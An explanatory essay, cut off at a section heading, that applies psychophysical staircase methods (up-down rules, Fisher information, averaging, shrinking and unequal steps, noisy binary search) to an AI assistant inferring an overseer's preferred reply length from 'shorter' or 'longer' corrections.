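# What psychophysical staircase methods teach about learning from more-or-less human corrections

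## More-or-less corrections and the staircase method

The staircase method, or up-and-down method, uses a series of two-way answers to find a particular level of an adjustable quantity. After each answer, the level moves up or down by one step according to a fixed rule, and it soon hovers around the point where both answers are equally common. Researchers in psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how people perceive quantities such as loudness and weight, have used staircases since the 1940s, for instance to find the faintest click a listener can hear.

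A person who oversees an AI system often gives answers of the same kind. Someone reading a draft can usually tell that it is too long but would struggle to say by how many words. A directional correction is a request for more or less of a quantity, with no amount given. Few researchers have applied staircase analysis to such corrections, so most of its lessons for AI oversight are inferred from psychophysics.

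### An overseer who wants 200 words

Suppose an assistant writes replies of x words, and the overseer, the person whose corrections it learns from, would like 200 words. This preferred length is the target, θ. The overseer never states the number, and may never have worked it out, but says "shorter" or "longer" after each reply. The first reply has 400 words.

If the overseer counted words and never made mistakes, the target length would be easy to find. An assistant that knew the target was between 0 and 400 words could halve the remaining range with every answer, and after nine answers the range would be less than one word wide. But people judge length by eye, and the same reader may find a 210-word reply a little long one day and a little short the next. *The Do’s and Don’ts of Psychophysical Methods for Interpretability of Psychometric Functions* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2019)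 describes the conventional account of such judgments. The perceived size of a stimulus varies randomly around an average that follows its physical size, and the observer compares the size perceived at that moment with an internal cut-off.

On this account the chance of each answer changes smoothly with the level. The curve that gives the chance is the psychometric function, written F(x). In the example, F(x) is the chance that the overseer says "shorter" to a reply of x words, and it follows a logistic curve:

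F(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − θ)/s))

The spread s, here 20 words, sets how gradually the curve rises. At 200 words the exponent is zero and the chance of "shorter" is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.50. At 220 words, one spread too long, the chance is 0.73. At 240 words it is 0.88, so the overseer still asks for a longer reply about one time in eight, even though the reply is already 40 words too long. The curve is symmetric, so at 160 words the chance of "shorter" is 0.12.

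The level at which both answers are equally likely is the 50% point. The example assumes that this point coincides with the target. Laboratory work on response criteria, the cut-offs at which people switch from one answer to the other, gives some reason to doubt that. The slope of a logistic curve at its 50% point is 1/(4s), here 0.0125 per word, so ten extra words raise the chance of "shorter" by about 12 percentage points. A larger spread makes answers near the target noisier. Doubling it to 40 would halve the slope, and a 240-word reply would then draw "shorter" only 73% of the time.

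Researchers measure spread in different ways. *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) uses the distance between two convenient points on the curve, such as the 50% and 75% points, which are 22 words apart here. Many other researchers use the standard deviation of a normal curve. *Adaptive Psychophysical Procedures* (Treutwein, 1995) gives a conversion by which that standard deviation is about 1.7 times s, or 34 words.

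### The simple up-down rule

The simplest staircase lowers the level by one step after every "shorter" and raises it by one step after every "longer". Treutwein's formula for the rule fits the example if Z is 1 when the overseer says "shorter" and 0 when the overseer says "longer":

x(next) = x − δ(2Z − 1)

The step size is δ, and the term in brackets is either +1 or −1. With δ = 40 words, the first twelve trials might run like this. The answers are invented but plausible given the chances in the third column.

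| Trial | Words | Chance of "shorter" | Answer | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | over 0.99 | shorter | |
| 2 | 360 | over 0.99 | shorter | |
| 3 | 320 | over 0.99 | shorter | |
| 4 | 280 | 0.98 | shorter | |
| 5 | 240 | 0.88 | shorter | |
| 6 | 200 | 0.50 | shorter | |
| 7 | 160 | 0.12 | longer | first |
| 8 | 200 | 0.50 | longer | |
| 9 | 240 | 0.88 | shorter | second |
| 10 | 200 | 0.50 | shorter | |
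| 11 | 160 | 0.12 | longer | third |
| 12 | 200 | 0.50 | shorter | fourth |

A reversal is a trial at which the staircase changes direction. The replies stop shrinking and start to grow at trial 7, then start to shrink again at trial 9. The usual estimate of the 50% point is the average level at the reversals, here (160 + 240 + 160 + 200)/4 = 190 words. Levitt recommends an even number of runs (series of steps in one direction) and at least six or eight reversals, so a laboratory would continue this test, which has only four reversals so far.

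The thirteenth reply would have 160 words. An assistant that took that length as its best guess of the target would be 40 words off, while the average of the reversals is 10 words off. Levitt treats deciding where to place trials and estimating the result as two separate problems. A system that learns from corrections can do the same, and so keep a better estimate of the target than the length of its latest reply.

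The level gathers around 200 words because the average move is back towards 200 from either side. At 240 words, the next move is 40 down with chance 0.88 and 40 up with chance 0.12, which averages about 30 words down. At 160 words, the average move is 30 words up. The average move is zero only where the two answers are equally likely, which is why Treutwein warns that the simple rule targets only the 50% point. Because the step never shrinks, individual replies keep straying to 160 and 240 words however long the overseer goes on correcting.

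Cornsweet (1962), in *The Staircase-Method in Psychophysics*, lists four things the experimenter has to decide in advance: where to start, how large to make the steps, when to stop, and when to change the step size. He advises making the steps large enough that no more than two, three or four identical answers come in a row before a reversal. The example breaks this advice because it starts so far from the target. The first three answers were almost certain in advance, so the assistant learned almost nothing from them. With steps of 5 words, it would have needed forty answers of "shorter" in a row to come down to 200. With steps of 400 words, it would have alternated between 400 words and an empty reply, and the record would have been the same whatever length the overseer preferred. When the start is far from the target, Cornsweet recommends beginning with large steps and switching to small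 ones. For a visual threshold, he suggests changing the intensity by 50% until the third reversal and by 10% afterwards, and he says a fairly reliable series takes 20 to 25 trials.

### From audiometers and explosives to a general method

Psychophysics has used directional answers since it began. Gustav Fechner, who founded the field, wrote in 1860 that people can judge at once whether one sensation is more than, less than or equal to another, but not how many times greater it is. But his procedures used many trials on stimuli far from the threshold. In the 1940s, several groups independently developed the idea of using each answer to choose the next stimulus.

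Georg von Békésy published one version in 1947, an audiometer that the patient controls. The patient holds down a button while the tone is audible, which makes it fainter, and releases the button when the tone becomes inaudible, which makes it louder again (Interacoustics, *Békésy Audiometry*, 2022). W. J. Dixon and A. M. Mood worked on explosives. They wanted to find how hard a blow sets off a given mixture when each specimen, struck by a falling weight, either explodes or does not. Their 1948 paper supplied the statistics for an up-and-down series of drop heights, and according to Treutwein they already saw that the same method would work for sensory thresholds.

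NATO standards still prescribe the up-and-down test for explosives. In *Stop using limiting stimuli as a measure of sensitivities of energetic materials*, Christensen and Novik (2026) compare it with the friction test that the United Nations recommends, in which the operator keeps lowering the load until six trials in a row produce no explosion. The UN manual leaves open how many intermediate loads to use, so they simulated the friction test 100,000 times on one imaginary material under each of two readings of the manual. The test classed the material as sensitive in 76.6% of runs under one reading and 87.6% under the other. The 50% point that an up-and-down test estimates is a property of the material, so changing the step size alters how quickly the estimate settles but not the value being estimated, which matters for corrections too.

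By the same reasoning, if an assistant shortened its replies until the overseer had let six in a row pass without complaint, their final length would depend partly on the size of its cuts. An assistant that estimates the length at which "shorter" and "longer" are equally likely corrections does not have this problem. This is an inference from Christensen and Novik's simulations, which did not involve AI, but the statistical argument does not depend on what the levels measure.

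Cornsweet's paper explained the method to psychologists, using a click threshold as the example. Nine years later Levitt generalised it with "transformed" rules, which change the level only after a particular sequence of answers and so settle at points other than 50%. For example, a rule that lowers the level only after two positive answers in a row settles where the probability of two in a row is 0.5, so the probability of each is 0.707.

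### Levitt's four assumptions

Levitt lists the assumptions that experimenters usually make when they run up-down or older procedures:

1. The chance of a positive answer rises steadily with the level, at least over the range of levels in use.
2. The psychometric function keeps its shape and position during the test.
3. The function has a specific mathematical form, such as the cumulative normal curve.
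4. Each answer is independent of the other answers and of the earlier stimuli.

He calls only the first one essential to the up-down procedure. The rest make experiments easier to design.

For reply length, the first assumption looks safe over the range that matters: the further a reply runs past 200 words, the likelier the overseer is to ask for a shorter one. It could still fail at the extremes. An overseer might take a 1,500-word reply for a report, judge it as one, and ask for more, so a staircase that started there would move further above the target. As for the third assumption, the example uses a logistic curve only to compute numbers, and the staircase rule doesn't depend on it. Averaging the reversals does rely on a weaker assumption about the curve's shape. Levitt says that this estimate has little bias if the curve is reasonably symmetric about its 50% point, and that the bias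 grows with the asymmetry.

The second assumption fails whenever the overseer's wishes change. Levitt says one strength of the simple rule is that the level follows a gradual drift, although nobody had yet determined how precisely it did so.

People most readily break the assumption that responses are independent. Cornsweet observes that someone who has said "no" four times in a row approaches the fifth trial in a different frame of mind from the first. Observers soon notice how the series works, and one who wants to cheat can steer it to any level and still produce a plausible record. They can even do this with their eyes closed, because alternating strictly between "yes" and "no" produces a flat plateau at any level. Levitt measured a milder effect in one listener who was detecting a 250 Hz tone. The listener was more likely to say "yes" after a "yes" than after a "no", and the curves for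 the two cases were about 1 decibel apart at the 50% level.

An overseer is even more susceptible to this than a laboratory observer, because the overseer knows that the assistant reacts to each answer. Out of habit, the overseer could keep answering "shorter" after the replies have passed the target length. A busy overseer who alternated answers without reading would produce the same plateau as Cornsweet's observer with closed eyes, so a steady length is poor evidence that the assistant has found the right one. Cornsweet's solution is to run two staircases from different starting points and choose at random which one supplies each trial. If they come together and stay together, the answers must depend on the stimuli. An assistant could do the same by starting one series at 400 words and another at 50, but it would have to send the overseer some replies that it has reason to think are the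 wrong length.

### How the parts correspond

| Part of the staircase | Click test | Corrected assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | a click | a reply |
| Level | intensity in decibels | length in words |
| Observer | the listener | the overseer |
| Answer | "yes" or "no" | "shorter" or "longer" |
| Level sought | hearing threshold | target θ |
| Applies the rule | the experimenter | the assistant's learning procedure |

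The match is close but not exact. Treutwein's review covers only tasks with two possible answers and a stimulus that varies along one dimension. A click can get fainter without changing in any other way, but a reply cut from 400 words to 360 also loses some content, and the overseer's next answer may be a reaction to that loss. Experimenters can also set an intensity exactly, while a language model aiming for 240 words may write 255.

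An experimenter wants a good estimate at the end of the series and can discard the early trials, but the overseer has to read every reply, including the long ones at the start. A procedure that is efficient in the laboratory may therefore still be irritating to work with. These are inferences from comparing the two situations, and experiments with machines that people correct could test them.

### Who knows the right answer

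Psychophysicists often run staircases on forced-choice tasks, in which the observer picks one of several alternatives. In a typical detection task, a tone sounds in one of two intervals and the listener says which. The experimenter knows where the tone was and can mark the answer right or wrong. Sperling, in *Type 1 and Type 2 Experiments*, calls such tasks Type 1. In a Type 2 task, the experimenter cannot define a correct answer. Sperling's example is a subject who sees a blue flash and a red flash and says which was brighter. Instruments can measure each flash's energy, but only the subject has access to its brightness.

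Directional corrections are Type 2. If the overseer says "shorter" about a 230-word reply, only the overseer's own wishes could show that correction to be mistaken. Sperling classes all preference scales as Type 2, whether for drinks or cars. Most preference training of language models uses pairwise comparisons, which record which of two outputs is better, and these are also Type 2.

An experimenter can give feedback on a Type 1 task, where it improves performance, but not on a Type 2 task, which it ruins. Sperling imagines rewarding people for objectively correct answers about the Müller-Lyer figure, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The subjects would learn to correct for the illusion when they answered, and the experimenter could no longer observe it. Likewise, overseers who learned from a style guide that 150 words is the proper length might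 start to report the guide's target instead of their own.

The curves differ too. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana point out that the psychometric function runs from 0 to 1 when listeners report whether they heard a tone, but from 0.5 to 1 when they choose between two presentations, because a listener who hears nothing still guesses right half the time. The simple up-down rule is useless on the second curve because it would lower the tone until the listener was only guessing. Experimenters instead use Levitt's transformed rules, which target the 70.7% point and rely on longer sequences of answers. Advice on step sizes or bias from this work applies to a different rule and a different curve, so anyone who wants to use it for "shorter" and "longer" corrections has to recompute it first.

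Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon (2013), in *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods*, use a related distinction. Class A observations establish which stimuli a person can tell apart, and Class B observations concern how things appear. Morgan and colleagues argue that a correct answer is necessary for Class A but not sufficient, because any psychometric function yields two measurements, a slope that measures discrimination and a midpoint that measures bias. The midpoint is often a nuisance in perception research, but it is what an assistant is trying to learn from an overseer's corrections. The slope matters mainly because it determines how many answers the assistant needs. Morgan and colleagues also warn that a change in the observer's cut-off can shift the midpoint as easily as a change in perception can, and this problem is just as serious for corrections.

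The results about staircases that seek a subjective 50% point therefore transfer most directly. Cornsweet's click test is described as detection, but it resembles these staircases because every trial contains a click, the listener reports only whether it was audible, and no answer counts as wrong. The computer simulations in *Using the standard staircase to measure the point of subjective equality* (1995) also directly support using the plain rule on subjective judgments. An earlier comparison had found the rule considerably more variable than a maximum-likelihood method, which refits the whole curve after every answer, but the simulations did not reproduce that disadvantage. The simulated observers had no moods or habits, so this result is more about the rule's arithmetic than about how people behave.

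*The reliability of MCLs with pure tones and damped wave trains* (1982) reports a hearing experiment very close to the case of the overseer. The researchers looked for the most comfortable loudness for each of ten young adults with normal hearing. Only the listener could judge what was comfortable, and could answer only "loud" or "soft" after each short train of sounds, while the steps shrank from 20 decibels to 10 and then to 5. When the researchers repeated the test, the group averages moved by only 1 to 2.5 decibels, less than with most other procedures for measuring comfortable loudness. This is weaker evidence that the method finds any one person's target reliably, because a group average can be steady while individual results are not. The differences between listeners were far larger, from 15 to 35 decibels, and the researchers concluded that a group average is too imprecise for prescribing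 a hearing aid. If preferences about length vary similarly, an assistant that pooled corrections from several overseers could settle on a length that suits none of them.

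## What the mathematics says about convergence

An assistant can halve the remaining range of possible lengths with every answer from an overseer who counts words and never makes a mistake. This method, called bisection, can identify one length among 1,024 with ten answers, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

When answers are noisy, a single mistake can keep bisection from reaching the target. Suppose again that the overseer wants 200 words and gives answers that follow a logistic curve with a spread of 20. Bisection between 0 and 1,024 words tries 512, then 256, 128 and 192. At 192 words the overseer mistakenly says "shorter" with probability 0.40, and if that happens, the assistant never again tries anything longer than 192 words.

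A staircase can recover from a wrong answer, though the error reduces its speed and precision by amounts that can be calculated. The calculations assume an attentive overseer, a single adjustable quantity and a fixed target, so they don't cover wrong answers caused by inattention or corrections to several quantities at once. Statisticians and computer scientists have proved the general theorems. The figures for the 200-word overseer are derived from the logistic curve, and any application to a real assistant is an inference.

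### How much one answer is worth

Fisher information measures how much one answer narrows the estimate of the target. Suppose the target moved up by one word. The chance of "shorter" at level x would drop by about f(x), the slope of the psychometric function there. The answer itself is random, like the toss of a biased coin, and has variance F(1 − F). A shift in the target is easy to detect when it changes the chance a lot and the answer varies little:

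I(x) = f(x)² / (F(x)(1 − F(x)))

The derivation of I(x) starts from the log probability of the answer, Z ln F + (1 − Z) ln(1 − F), where Z is 1 for "shorter" and 0 for "longer". Its derivative with respect to θ is −f(Z − F)/(F(1 − F)). Squaring this and averaging over the two possible answers gives I(x), because the average of (Z − F)² is F(1 − F). The information from independent answers adds up, and with many answers the smallest achievable standard error is one over the square root of the total information.

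On the logistic curve, f equals F(1 − F)/s, so the information per answer is F(1 − F)/s². It peaks at 1/(4s²) at the target, where F is one half. The best standard error after n answers is therefore 2s/√n. For the 200-word overseer that is 40/√n, or 4 words after 100 answers and 2 words after 400. Doubling the precision takes four times as many answers, whereas without noise it would take only one more.

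Answers far from the target contribute little to this total. An answer about a 240-word reply carries 42% of the maximum, one about a 280-word reply 7%, and one about a 400-word reply about 0.02%. Matching one answer about a 200-word reply would therefore take roughly 5,500 answers about 400-word replies. An answer of "shorter" at 400 words makes it very unlikely that the overseer wants 600, but it barely helps to choose between 195 and 205.

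An assistant would learn more from each correction if the overseer named a number instead of a direction, and *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (Kipnis and Duchi, 2017) shows how much more when the noise is normally distributed. In its set-up, many sensors each take a noisy reading of the same quantity and transmit a single bit, which may depend on the earlier bits. The reading corresponds to the overseer's sense of the right length at a given moment, and the bit corresponds to the correction. A full reading with standard deviation σ carries information 1/σ². At the target the normal curve has slope 1/(σ√(2π)), so one bit carries 2/(πσ²), which is 2/π or about 64% as much. Kipnis and Duchi proved that no way of choosing the bits does better in the long run. The assistant therefore needs about 157 directional corrections to learn as much as it would from 100 numerical ones.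 For logistic noise, the same calculation gives 75%.

That is a small loss from leaving out the amount. The comparison may even overstate it, because it assumes the number and the direction are equally noisy. If Fechner was right that people judge direction more easily than amount, an overseer's numbers would be noisier than the judgments behind "shorter" and "longer".

*Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements* (Kipnis and Duchi, 2019) extended the result to a wider family of symmetric noise distributions for which the information peaks at the target. If the noise were instead uniform, so that the overseer's sense of the right length never strayed beyond a hard limit, answers near that limit could rule out some targets, and the error could shrink faster than 1/√n. Human judgment probably has no such hard limit, but the best place to ask still depends on the shape of the noise.

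The same paper gives a bound on the average error in which the assistant's prior knowledge adds a fixed amount of information to that from the answers. A bell-shaped prior with a standard deviation of 40 words adds 1/1,600, exactly as much as one answer at the target. A good first guess saves the overseer from reading many overlong replies, but it hardly changes the precision after 100 answers.

Kipnis and Duchi also show that, in theory, one adjustment is enough to reach the best precision. The assistant asks a small first batch of questions at one level, estimates the target from the share of "shorter" answers, and asks all remaining questions at that estimate. The theorem applies in the limit of very many answers, and the method requires the assistant to know the shape of the curve. If the first batch were 100 questions about 400-word replies, the assistant would almost certainly hear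 "shorter" 100 times and be unable to estimate the target. Asking at levels fixed in advance is worse, because it reaches the best precision only for a few targets.

### Why a fixed step never settles

The simple staircase does not need to know the curve. Oron (2007), in *Up-and-Down and the Percentile-Finding Problem*, analyses it as a random walk, in which the next level depends only on the present level and a random answer. After a while the starting point no longer matters, and each level takes up a fixed share of the replies, π(x). These shares form the stationary distribution. Since the walk moves one step at a time, it must go from x up to x + δ as often as it comes back down:

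π(x)(1 − F(x)) = π(x + δ)F(x + δ)

With δ = 40, the 240-word level occurs 0.57 times as often as the 200-word level (0.50/0.88). Repeating this calculation for each pair of neighbouring levels gives 44% of replies at 200 words, 25% each at 160 and 240, and 3% each at 120 and 280. The shares fall increasingly steeply on both sides, so replies far from 200 words are rare. Oron cites a proof that the most common level is always within one step of the 50% point.

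For small steps there is a simple formula for the scatter. Let b be the slope of the psychometric function at the target. At a distance d from the target, "shorter" and "longer" differ in probability by about 2bd, so the average correction closes a fraction 2bδ of the gap. This reduces the variance V by about 4bδV per answer, while the randomness of the answer adds about δ². The two balance when

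V = δ/(4b)

On the logistic curve b is 1/(4s), so the variance is δs. *Central Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent Quantile Estimators* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that the stationary distribution approaches a normal curve with this variance as the step shrinks. The paper studies stochastic gradient descent, which trains neural networks by small successive adjustments. When this method estimates a median at a constant learning rate, it works the same way as the simple staircase, moving the estimate up by a fixed amount if the next observation lies above it and down by the same amount otherwise. That amount is the staircase's step δ, and it equals half the learning rate.

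The formula gives a standard deviation of 20 words for δ = 20 and 10 words for δ = 5. Halving the standard deviation requires a step one quarter the size, so coming down from 400 words takes about four times as many corrections. The table gives exact or nearly exact values for the random walk, which are somewhat worse than the formula's when the step is large.

| Step size (words) | Average number of corrections from 400 to the first 200-word reply | Long-run standard deviation of the latest reply | Standard error of the average of 100 levels after arrival |
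|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 35 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 11 | 22 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 51 | 10 | 4.1 |

The descent at δ = 5 takes 51 corrections rather than 40 because the walk slows near the target, where more and more answers point the wrong way. To reduce the scatter of the latest reply to 4 words, the assistant would need steps of 0.8 words and at least 250 corrections just to reach the target. But 100 well-placed answers contain enough information to estimate the target that precisely.

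### What averaging recovers

The precision shown in the last column of the table comes from averaging the levels. A level that stays in the same region must have received nearly equal numbers of "shorter" and "longer" answers, so the average of Z over a long series is close to one half. Near the target, Z is equal to 1/2 + b(x − θ) plus noise with a variance of about 1/4. If the average of Z is one half, the average level must differ from the target by the average noise divided by b. The standard error of that difference is 1/(2b√n), which on the logistic curve is 2s/√n, the best that any estimate can achieve. The step size affects this precision only through the small losses in the table, which come from the bend of the curve.

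The latest level, by contrast, reflects only the most recent answers. Setting its variance, δ/(4b), equal to that of the best estimate from m answers, 1/(4b²m), gives m = 1/(bδ). At δ = 20 the latest level is about as accurate as an estimate from 4 answers, and at δ = 5 from 16, even if the overseer has given hundreds of corrections. An assistant that changes its behaviour by a fixed amount after each correction and keeps no record would lose the information in the rest. Applying the random-walk result to machines is an inference, but it assumes only that the assistant follows the staircase rule.

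Averaging has to begin after the descent. With steps of 20 words, the replies on the way down exceed the target by 200, 180, 160 words and so on, 1,100 in total, and including them would raise an average over 100 replies by 11 words. With steps of 5 words, the average would rise by at least 41 words. If the overseer gives 105 corrections in all, steps of 40 words leave about 100 answers to average and a standard error of 5.0 words, while steps of 5 words leave 54 answers and a standard error of 5.6. An assistant that averages can therefore use large steps, the opposite of the advice for one that uses its latest level.

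The usual laboratory estimate averages only the levels at the reversals. Oron judges this estimator inferior in general, but Levitt reports that in large experiments it was almost as precise as maximum-likelihood estimates.

Theory supports averaging under a constant step size more generally, although the average can be biased. *Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent for Probabilistic Modeling* (2018) reports that the latest value's distance from the optimum is typically proportional to the square root of the step size, while the average's error is proportional to the step size. *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains* (2017) adds that the average's error vanishes when the loss function is quadratic. For a staircase, a quadratic loss corresponds to a psychometric function that is a straight line over the levels visited. The logistic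 curve bends equally on both sides of the target, so the errors largely cancel. On an asymmetric curve they would not, and collecting more answers would not remove the resulting bias.

*Computing the Bias of Constant-step Stochastic Approximation with Markovian Noise* (Allmeier and Gast, 2024) gives a way to correct that kind of bias. If the error is nearly proportional to the step, it can be estimated from two series with different steps. For example, if the average settles at 206 words with steps of 40 and at 203 words with steps of 20, extending the line to a step of zero gives 200. The proof allows noise to depend on earlier noise, as it may in an overseer's answers, but it requires smoothness conditions that two-way answers do not obviously meet.

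### Shrinking the step

Another way to stop the wandering is to make the steps smaller after each answer. Robbins and Monro suggested in 1951 that the step at trial n should be c/n, for some constant c. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the level can in principle reach a target at any distance, even though the steps shrink toward zero.

Levitt gives the best constant as c = 0.5/b. A derivation shows why. If the curve is roughly straight near the target, the variance of the level after n answers approaches

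c² / (n(4bc − 1))

The variance is smallest at c = 1/(2b), where it equals 1/(4b²n), the limit set by the Fisher information. The latest level is then as good as the best estimate, so averaging is unnecessary. Doubling c from this value raises the variance by a third, which is the 25% loss of efficiency that Levitt reports. Halving c from the best value makes 4bc − 1 zero, and the formula no longer applies. The error still shrinks, but more slowly than 1/√n, so the efficiency falls towards zero as the answers accumulate. Levitt puts this loss at close to 100% and advises experimenters in doubt to choose the larger first step.

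For the 200-word overseer the best constant is 40 words, so the steps are 40, 20, 13.3, 10 and so on. With a constant of 10 words, the error would shrink in proportion to one over the fourth root of n, so halving the error would take sixteen times as many answers.

The descent from 400 words is an even greater problem. The level can fall by at most c(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) in n corrections. If every answer were "shorter", covering the 200 words to the target would take 7 corrections with c = 80 and 83 with c = 40. With c = 20 it would take more than 12,000, and with c = 10 more than 270 million. The constant that is best in the long run is therefore already a poor choice for this overseer, because the long-run theory applies only once the level is close to the target.

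Levitt's practical version keeps the step constant within each stage. He suggests halving it after the first, third, seventh and fifteenth runs, and starting each new stage at the average of the previous peaks and valleys. In Wetherill's simulations, a single halving, preferably after the third run, was almost as efficient as the Robbins–Monro rule. That result required the experimenter to know the standard deviation of the curve to within a factor of two and the 50% point to within two standard deviations. For the 200-word overseer, two standard deviations are roughly 70 words, so a first reply of 400 words is far outside that range.

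Combining the two ideas removes the need to know b. Kipnis and Duchi proved that if the steps shrink more slowly than 1/n and the assistant averages the levels, the average reaches the best possible variance in the long run. Steps of 40/n^(3/4) meet their conditions. They would bring the level from 400 to 200 words in 20 "shorter" answers, compared with 83 for steps of 40/n. The guarantee holds only in the limit of many answers, so an assistant with 50 corrections would still benefit from leaving the descent out of its average. Shrinking steps also make it harder to follow an overseer whose target moves.

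### Searching with noisy answers

Computer scientists have studied the same problem as noisy binary search. In the version Karp and Kleinberg posed in 2007, n coins lie in a row, and the chance of heads is unknown but never decreases along the row. The task is to find a coin whose chance of heads is within ε of one half. If each coin stands for a reply length and heads for the correction "shorter", this is the search for the 50% point.

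The obvious method is to bisect, repeating each question until the majority answer is trustworthy. Meister and Nietert (2021), in *Learning with Comparison Feedback*, explain that this takes a number of answers proportional to log n × log log n/ε². The extra log log n arises because a mistake in any of the roughly log n rounds ruins the result, so each round needs some additional repetition. Karp and Kleinberg found two methods that need only a constant multiple of log n/ε² answers, and proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

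Which method needs the fewest answers depends heavily on the constants. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, estimate that the better of Karp and Kleinberg's methods beats plain repetition only with more than about 10^(10^11) coins. Their own method needs about ln n/(2ε²) answers when ε is small and n is very large, and they proved that no method can do noticeably better in the worst case. In their experiments with ε = 0.1, it beat plain repetition from about 1,000 coins upwards, and with a billion coins plain repetition needed 2.3 times as many answers.

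The method gives every candidate the same weight at first and asks about the one that divides the total weight in half. After "shorter", it multiplies the weights of all shorter candidates by 1 + 2ε and those of all longer ones by 1 − 2ε, then asks about the new midpoint. A wrong answer lowers the right candidate's weight but never rules it out. When the questions run out, the latest midpoint is not a safe choice because, as with the staircase, the whole history is more reliable than its last entry. Gretta and Price proved that a fixed share of all the midpoints tried are good enough, so they pick candidates spread evenly through that list and test them again.

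For 1,024 lengths and ε = 0.1, the main term is about 344 answers. On the 200-word overseer's curve, a chance within 0.1 of one half means a length within about 8 words of the target. The staircase average came closer than that with about 110 answers, including the descent. The search bound is higher because it covers the worst case, an overseer who is right only 60% of the time even about a reply that is hundreds of words too long. On the logistic curve, answers far from the target are almost always right, so the assistant needs few of them to get through that part of the range.

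Most of the answers are therefore needed for lengths near the target. Suppose the assistant is testing whether a particular length is too long, and the person answers "shorter" with probability 1/2 + ε. After m answers about that length, the observed share of "shorter" has a standard error of about 1/(2√m), so the excess over one half equals two standard errors when m = 1/ε². That takes 7 answers for a 240-word reply, 67 for a 210-word reply and about 1,600 for a 202-word reply.

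This calculation agrees with the Fisher information on how many answers are needed, even though answers at the target carry the most information. For a difference of 2 words to equal two standard errors, the assistant's estimate of the target must have a standard error of 1 word. The standard error is 40/√n, so this takes 1,600 answers, and more if the questions are asked further from the target. The last few words take so many answers because of the precision demanded. An overseer who accepts a standard error of 5 words can stop after 64 well-placed answers.

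All these figures also depend on the noise being random. Meister and Nietert replace it with an adversary who decides, before each question, what the overseer will prefer at that moment, while the assistant tries to find the median of those preferences. When the required ε is very small, of the order of 1/n, the number of answers needed grows at least in proportion to n/ε² rather than log n/ε². They also prove that every deterministic method, which includes the staircase, can end up with an error that more answers do not reduce, because an adversary who can predict each question can construct two histories of preferences that produce identical answers but have different medians. Real overseers are not adversaries, but one who had learned the assistant's rule and answered out of habit would also break the assumption of independent noise that the 1/√n rate depends on.

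## Simulations of step size and bias

The staircases so far moved up and down by equal amounts, but a real assistant might cut text cautiously, to avoid losing content, and add it freely. It might instead treat "shorter" as an instruction to remove a fifth of the reply. These choices change the length at which its replies settle, and more corrections do not remove the resulting error.

### Where unequal steps balance

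A staircase settles where the expected movement up cancels the expected movement down. If a reply shrinks by Δdown after "shorter" and grows by Δup after "longer", the average move is zero when F(x)Δdown = (1 − F(x))Δup, which gives

P("shorter") = Δup / (Δup + Δdown)

With equal steps, the simple rule finds the 50% point, where the overseer is equally likely to say "longer" or "shorter". If the assistant instead adds 20 words after "longer" and cuts 10 after "shorter", each "longer" undoes two "shorter" answers, so the length stays steady on average only where the overseer says "shorter" two times in three. On the logistic curve with a target of 200 and a spread of 20, that happens at 200 + 20 ln 2, or about 214 words. The long-run average length of the replies is higher, about 216.5 words, because the curve is flatter above 214 than below it, so the length strays further above.

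Percentage steps have the same problem, though less obviously. An assistant that changes its length by 20% each time goes from 200 words to 160 after "shorter", and then only to 192 after "longer". On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances are equal ratios, the step up is ln 1.2 = 0.182 and the step down is 0.223. The steps therefore balance where the overseer has a 45% chance of saying "shorter", which is at about 196 words. Multiplying by 1.2 after "longer" and dividing by 1.2 after "shorter" makes the steps equal.

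These figures are derived on the assumption that the overseer's curve does not change, and most of the simulations below assume the same. Their "observer" is a formula that gives the chance of an answer at the current level. The program then draws a random number to decide the answer, so the observer has no memory, habits or changing standards.

### Transformed and weighted rules

Experimenters often want to find a point other than 50%, which they can do by changing either the rule or the steps. Levitt changed the rule. The two-in-a-row version leads to the 70.7% point, and requiring three in a row leads to 79.4%, because 0.794³ is about one half.

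An assistant that distrusted single complaints could end up with such a rule by accident. If it shortened its replies only after two consecutive requests for "shorter", but lengthened them after any request for "longer", it would settle near 218 words, or near 227 if it waited for three requests for "shorter". Levitt lists a rule for a different purpose that avoids this. It requires two matching answers out of at most three before a change in either direction, so it still converges on the 50% point. Levitt and Rabiner used it in a speech test whose curve flattened sharply at 80% intelligibility, and it widened the range over which the curve was roughly symmetric.

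Kaernbach (1991), in *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method*, made the steps unequal instead. The level drops by one step after every correct answer and rises by three after every error, so it balances at 75% correct. Tyler and Gorea had earlier used a similar method, in which a correct answer lowered the level only one time in three, and concluded that it converged on 79% correct. Kaernbach pointed out that it also converges on 75%.

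Kaernbach simulated 10,000 runs per condition with an observer who guessed correctly half the time on inaudible signals. Each run began at a level where the observer was right 99.7% of the time. At its best step size, the weighted rule produced about 5% less error than Levitt's two-in-a-row rule, or the same precision in about 10% less time. The best step was about one sixth of the distance between the levels where the observer was right 60% and 90% of the time. Steps that were too small were worse than steps that were too large, because short runs did not reach the threshold.

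The balance condition is only a first approximation to where such staircases end up. García-Pérez examined them in *Forced-choice staircases with fixed step sizes* (1998) and found that the percentage on which they converged depended more on the sizes of the steps than on the up-down rule. Four combinations gave dependable convergence:

| Correct answers in a row before a step down | Step down divided by step up | Convergence point (% correct) |
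|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2845 | 77.85 |
| 2 | 0.5488 | 80.35 |
| 3 | 0.7393 | 83.15 |
| 4 | 0.8415 | 85.84 |

The balance condition predicts all four percentages at these step ratios. For the rule with two correct answers, with a ratio of 0.5488, the chance of two in a row must be 1/(1 + 0.5488), or 0.646, and the square root of that is 0.8035. With equal steps, the point a staircase finds can shift with the step size, so the 70.7% and 79.4% in Levitt's scheme are only nominal. Even the dependable combinations needed long runs, since estimates from runs of up to 20 reversals remained biased.

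### Why forced-choice curves are lopsided

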